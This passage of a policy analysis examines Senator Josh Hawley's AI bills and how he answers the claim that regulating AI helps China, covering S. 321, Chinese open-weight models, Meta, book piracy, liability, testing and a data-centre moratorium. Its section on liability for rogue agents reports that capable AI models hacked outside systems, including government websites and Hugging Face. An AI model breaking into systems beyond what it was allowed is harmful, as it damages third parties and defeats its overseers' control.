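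This objection depends on the literal text, and Hawley could meet much of it by exempting published code. That exemption would not help with joint research. Gupta and Reddie found that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese AI papers have an American one. Both percentages count the same joint papers, so the gap implies only that China publishes nearly twice as many AI papers. It doesn't show that Americans seek out Chinese partners more than the reverse, though Gupta and Reddie took the gap as a sign of that. The 19% still matters because section 4 would make most of these collaborations illegal for the American author.

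They also expect the split to help China build substitutes. Huawei already has a rival to PyTorch called MindSpore, which Chinese engineers have tuned for Huawei's chips. If the engineers had put that work into PyTorch, Americans could have used it too.

A large company can afford to comply with the bill by paying for lawyers, software audits and a system that checks who is downloading its models. Gupta and Reddie point out that start-ups, universities and independent researchers often can't.

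### Who would gain

The best evidence on the American market is a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, published almost two years after the bill. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, released it on 20 November 2026. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's three examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor.

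Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen model for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and thought that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. These companies are plainly past the experimental stage, but these examples don't show how common such use is, and the chairmen concede that it is hard to track.

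Hawley's argument about money and data applies only weakly to these companies. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

The House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) also concludes that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want. If so, companies that lost access to new Chinese models would have to accept weaker American open-weight models or pay for closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three would gain customers and face less pressure to cut prices.

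Section 3's export ban would also help companies that keep their models on their own servers, because they can turn away Chinese customers. Companies that publish their weights cannot control who copies them, so the ban would discourage Americans from releasing open-weight models, and S. 321 would also remove the Chinese ones. The bill has no provisions on mergers, prices or other aspects of domestic market power to offset this advantage.

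The bill would hurt some large companies. Microsoft would lose its Beijing lab, and Nvidia would lose its remaining sales in China. Sellers of closed models would benefit more slowly if customers could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic seem most likely to benefit, since they sell mainly closed models and have no Chinese lab to lose.

The chairmen would dispute that cheap Chinese models are good for competition. They say that state funds and subsidised computing keep the developers in business despite heavy losses, that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Smalley that China uses state money to kill competition. On this view, a ban now would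 prevent a Chinese monopoly later. The worry is reasonable, but open weights limit the danger, because a Chinese developer that charges more for its next model still can't easily take back the one Airbnb already runs.

Security is a better reason for restrictions than money. The report warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies can rename and adapt a model until nobody knows where it came from. Those risks are more serious when a model helps run a power grid than when it helps someone book a holiday.

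### Narrower bans

The chairmen similarly recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and they wanted a national effort to build American open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), investigators had examined whether American policy does enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. S. 321 would remove the cheap Chinese option.

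The *No Adversarial AI Act* is narrower still. Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in June 2025. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, whose DeepSeek report had called for a ban on federal purchases, introduced a House version the same day. A federal council would compile a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries and update it at least every 180 days, and the White House budget office would publish it. Agencies would then have to "review and consider" removing the listed systems, which is weaker than a ban. They could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical functions. Airbnb and the student could still use Chinese models, so the bill would have little effect on competition outside government. In July 2026, Cotton asked the administration to go further and restrict what government contractors use.

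Neither bill has made much progress. LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, lists Hawley as the only sponsor of S. 321, which has been in the Senate Judiciary Committee since the day he introduced it. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Senate version of the No Adversarial AI Act has bipartisan sponsors, but PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists it as still in committee.

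The Trump administration has avoided a general ban too. In July 2026, officials were considering purchasing limits and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to Axios reporting cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier studied putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. By mid-October it had not listed them over the alleged distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

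The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill in Congress to encourage the use of American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A good American open-weight model would reduce reliance on China without forcing Airbnb to buy from OpenAI. But S. 321's export ban, as Hawley wrote it, would make releasing such a model legally dangerous.

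## How does Hawley answer the claim that regulating AI companies helps China?

S. 321 mostly restricts dealings with China, but Hawley's other AI bills restrict American companies at home, and his Republican colleagues say those bills would help China. He has replied in several hearings, a speech and an op-ed. He says that companies which warn about China have courted it themselves and use the warning to ask for favours, that a lead held by a few companies does little for other Americans, and that AI is a product whose makers should answer for the harm it does.

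### Companies that courted Beijing

On 9 April 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing on Facebook's relations with the Chinese government. The witness was Sarah Wynn-Williams, the company's director of global public policy until it fired her in 2017. An arbitrator had barred her from criticising Meta, as the company is now called, and senators said Meta was threatening her with a $50,000 penalty for each disparaging remark.

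In her written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) alleged that Facebook began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on AI and other technologies in 2015 to help China outcompete American companies. She said the company had built censorship tools with the party, and that executives had decided to give the party access to user data, including Americans'. She also said Facebook had deleted the account of a Chinese dissident living in the United States because Beijing demanded it, and that Meta's open-weight model, Llama, had contributed significantly to DeepSeek.

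*Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China* (Ortutay, 2025) quotes Meta's reply that the testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". Meta said that its interest in China had been public for more than a decade and that it does not operate its services there today. Wynn-Williams called that a lie, because Meta's filings show China as its second-biggest market. The two claims are easier to reconcile than either side admitted, because people in China can't normally use Facebook, but Chinese companies spend billions of dollars advertising on it to customers abroad.

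Her testimony is stronger on the censorship tools and the user data, for which she says she has documents, than on Llama. She left the company more than five years before Meta released Llama, so she did not see from the inside how Chinese developers came to use it. She drew a "straight line" from the 2015 briefings to Chinese military models based on Llama, but Chinese engineers could download Llama like anyone else, without help from those briefings.

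Hawley was still pursuing the matter in July 2026, when he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In the letter, which his Senate office published in *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had not obtained a judgment that any of the whistleblower's statements was false. The lack of a judgment proves little, since by his own account the arbitrator's order applies whether or not she told the truth. More usefully, he asked Meta to explain in detail, by 14 August, any part of her testimony that it disputed.

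It was Blumenthal who connected this to regulation. He told the April hearing that Meta had spent millions on lobbying "to argue that antitrust and AI regulations harm national security" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). If Wynn-Williams is right, Meta had no credibility to make that argument.

Meta's argument could still be correct despite its hypocrisy. A law that slows American developers would do so regardless of what Facebook did in 2015, and it would also slow OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their chatbots in China. The hearing does give Hawley a reason to discount Meta's word, which matters because Congress gets much of its information about the burdens of regulation from the companies it would regulate.

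### Pirated books

At a hearing on 16 July 2025 about AI companies that had trained their models on pirated books, Hawley said that when the companies say "we can't let China beat us", they mean "give us truckloads of cash and let us steal everything from you".

*Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, contains the evidence Hawley had. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors who are suing Meta, testified that the company had taken more than 200 terabytes of books and articles from pirate sites. He said it had also passed more than 40 terabytes on to other users, because the file-sharing method it used uploads as well as downloads. According to Pritt, Meta had first assigned two people to look into buying licences part-time, then decided that licensing would take too long.

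In one exhibit, a Meta engineer wrote of cutting corners so as not to let "the bad guys win". Hawley called this "the beat-China argument". Pritt, who was on Hawley's side, corrected him, saying he thought the bad guys were OpenAI and Meta's other competitors. The correction arguably helps Hawley's case, since it suggests that the engineer was thinking of a race against another American company. It also shows that Hawley was quick to see the China argument in a document that did not mention China.

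Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was the only witness to defend the companies. He argued that training a model on books can be fair use, the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges had just ruled that way in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though they disagreed about whether it mattered that the copies were pirated. With 44 lawsuits pending, Lee wanted Congress to wait for the courts. He also cited the view of David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, that the United States would lose the race with China without fair use.

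Hawley asked whether the authors were not also citizens of the United States. He said that what Lee called a national benefit was really the enrichment of multinational corporations "incidentally based in the United States". Chinese developers can take the same books from the same pirate sites without paying, so an American company that has to pay is at some disadvantage. The exchange did not address how large that disadvantage is.

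Pritt's evidence suggests the cost of licensing books is small for a company like Meta. He said Meta had considered spending tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on licences. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $70 billion, so even $500 million would have been less than 1% of it. The full price could be much higher, because Meta had not tried to license everything it later took. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a piracy case. A start-up might not survive a bill that size, though a rich company can. A duty to pay for books would probably do little to help China, but it could help the largest American companies against smaller ones.

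Hawley returned to the subject in late April 2026, at a Judiciary Committee hearing on China's theft of American inventions. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Senate Hearing on AI and IP*, a second-hand summary, he asked whether loosening copyright to compete with foreign adversaries would undermine the system that the companies claim to defend. The question is especially awkward for OpenAI, which complained to the House Select Committee that DeepSeek had copied its models' outputs and is itself accused by authors of copying their books.

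Hawley's comparison shows that both kinds of copying are unfair, but it doesn't fully answer the race argument. China gains an ability when DeepSeek copies an American model, while OpenAI's copying of an American novel hurts the novelist and doesn't change the US lead over China.

### Who benefits from an American lead

In his third reply, Hawley accepts that the United States should lead in AI and asks what purpose that lead should serve. At a technology conference in April 2025, he said politicians should be able to tell the middle class and blue-collar workers honestly that AI will be good for them, according to his Senate office's *ICYMI* (2025).

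Hawley was much gloomier that September at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. "The most powerful people in America will be more powerful than ever," he said, according to UnHerd (2025). He predicted a caste system run by "tech barons" and cited estimates that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He called for property rights over personal data, tighter limits on children's use of AI and stricter oversight of AI at work. He also wanted to reserve some tasks for people, including driving and giving medical advice.

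By June 2026 Hawley had a local example from Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000 people. His op-ed for The Free Press, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), describes how the city council approved a $6 billion data centre and how, a few weeks later, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. Hawley wrote that to "lead the world on technology while preserving our values", the country should listen to the people of Festus. The op-ed does not mention China. Hawley saw the basic question as who sets the rules, and he accused Big Tech of wanting "technocratic oligarchy".

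This is the concern about power in its purest form, which may be why he saw no need to mention China.

Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that anyone who worries about Elon Musk controlling AI should worry much more about the Chinese Communist Party controlling it. In her interview, which Chicago's Morning Answer summarised in *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, she granted that Hawley's concerns were real. But she thought he shared a weakness with Warren and Sanders, in that all three like big government when they are running it.

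Her comparison works only if Hawley's rules would hand the lead to China, which is the claim in dispute. Making a data centre pay for its own electricity does not put Beijing in charge of American AI. But Hawley has not said how much of the lead he would trade for the protections he wants, and some of his ideas would give up more of it than others. His proposal to keep driving for humans is probably the most vulnerable to the China objection. OpenAI could go on training models under such a rule, but American hauliers would give up driverless trucks while Chinese companies gained years of practice with them. Hawley would have to argue that protecting truckers' jobs justifies falling behind in that technology.

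### Liability for rogue agents

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases of their most capable models hacking outside systems, including government websites. After one of these cases, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. He held a hearing on the problem on 30 September.

At a hearing described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley said that AI agents are a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". The day before, he had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both.

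Most of the other Republicans in the room wanted to talk about China. Rick Scott of Florida, a sponsor of the No Adversarial AI Act, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa admitted some fears about the technology but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." In the reported remarks, neither senator explained why a reckless company should not have to pay for the damage.

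Companies could reasonably worry about juries deciding years later what counted as reckless in a field that changes every few months, and that might make them slower to release new agents. But recklessness is a lenient standard. The victim has to show that the company ignored a serious risk, so a company that tests its agents and isolates them properly should have a good defence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. Ohm also pointed out that existing state law could already support such lawsuits. If so, part of Hawley's bill would only clarify a liability that American companies already have.

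Hawley's strongest reply is his argument about liability. American carmakers and drug companies also have foreign rivals, but Congress doesn't excuse them from paying for defective products for that reason. And if an American AI agent disables a hospital's computers, the hospital is no better off than if the attack had come from China.

Two of his other bills rest on the same idea. The AI LEAD Act, which he sponsors with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue in federal court. The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, but the full Senate has not voted on it, which Hawley blames on pressure from technology companies.

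### Government testing of models

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is meant to catch dangers before they cause harm, whereas liability applies afterwards. It would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI and estimate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. The bill therefore covers Hawley's worries about both corporate power and China.

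The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only well-funded companies can reach. These developers would have to take part in the programme and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and the model's weights. A developer that refused could not release the model commercially and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban depends only on whether a developer takes part, so a company that cooperated could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests.

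The bill would give officials a lot of information from AI companies, but less authority over them than Hawley's 2023 proposal to license developers would have. Officials might gain more authority later, because the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and if superintelligence looked likely, the plan's options would include nationalisation. Hawley wrote in his op-ed that "a country governed by experts is not a republic", yet his bill relies heavily on the department's experts. Congress would still have to approve any permanent system they designed.

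The bill's effect on the race with China is hard to predict. How long testing would delay the companies depends on how quickly the department worked. A second copy of a company's weights would give Chinese spies a second target, though the department also oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience protecting secrets. Government testers might also find a flaw before a foreign adversary could exploit it. The bill would spare start-ups because it exempts smaller developers.

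After the summer's hacking incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained in September 2026. Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. At the White House on 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

### The moratorium on data centres

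On 11 November 2026, days after Republicans lost the Senate in the midterm elections, Hawley posted a list of what his party should do in its last six weeks in control. The list included a moratorium on data centres, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. He was the first Republican senator to call for such a moratorium, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). His spokesperson said it should last until Congress passes a "bill of rights" guaranteeing that data centres will not raise people's electricity rates.

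The moratorium is harder to reconcile with beating China than any of Hawley's other proposals. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, and the case for denying Nvidia's chips to China rests on the idea that computing capacity decides who leads. If that is right, the United States would weaken its own position by refusing to build data centres for its chips. Neither Hawley's post nor his spokesperson's explanation mentioned China, and he has not explained how the moratorium fits with the rest of his policy.

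Remarks Hawley made in March suggest one possible answer. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had just introduced a bill to stop all new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Hawley did not endorse it, but said that it "gets at" local worries about electricity and water. He warned that residents would "start saying no to all of these data centers" without guarantees on both, as quoted in St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026). Festus voters had reason to agree with him. On this view, few data centres will be built unless the public accepts the terms, so a short pause might lead to more computing capacity in the end.

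The moratorium would have to be short, however, and it would end only when Congress passed a ratepayer guarantee, which it has so far failed to do. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act in February to make data centres supply their own power, but it has not become law. The Senate recently blocked a bill from Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, that would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and infrastructure they need, even though Trump had said he would sign it. If Congress could not pass a guarantee with the president's support, the moratorium could last for years.

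Meanwhile the companies could build abroad. Trump complained in September that Google wanted to put a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. A long halt would also help companies that already own many data centres, because newcomers would have to rent from them. These include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the companies Hawley most distrusts.

Critics who raised China were mostly talking about the Sanders bill, months before Hawley's post. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy" that would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and PBS reported that John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. Their objection applies equally to Hawley's moratorium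 while it is in effect.

In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan said that Hawley had identified a real problem but that the national halt he called for was "a blunt and economically costly response". Hasan would rather make developers pay the extra costs of the power they use. This would not stop anyone from building, and it is very close to what Hawley's own GRID Act would do.

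Hawley will have less power to press these issues after Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, because he will lose both of his subcommittee chairmanships. He has used the Judiciary subcommittee to investigate Meta, and the Homeland Security subcommittee held the hearing on rogue agents. Chairs choose hearing topics and lead investigations, so the Meta inquiry will depend on whether Democrats want to continue it. Blumenthal may want to, since he opened his own investigation of Meta's business in China in 2025.

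Hawley will have to reintroduce his bills in the new Congress, where he will be in the minority. Blumenthal will be in the majority, which could make it easier to get their joint bills through committee. Most of those bills would still need 60 votes in the full Senate, and Trump would still have to sign them.
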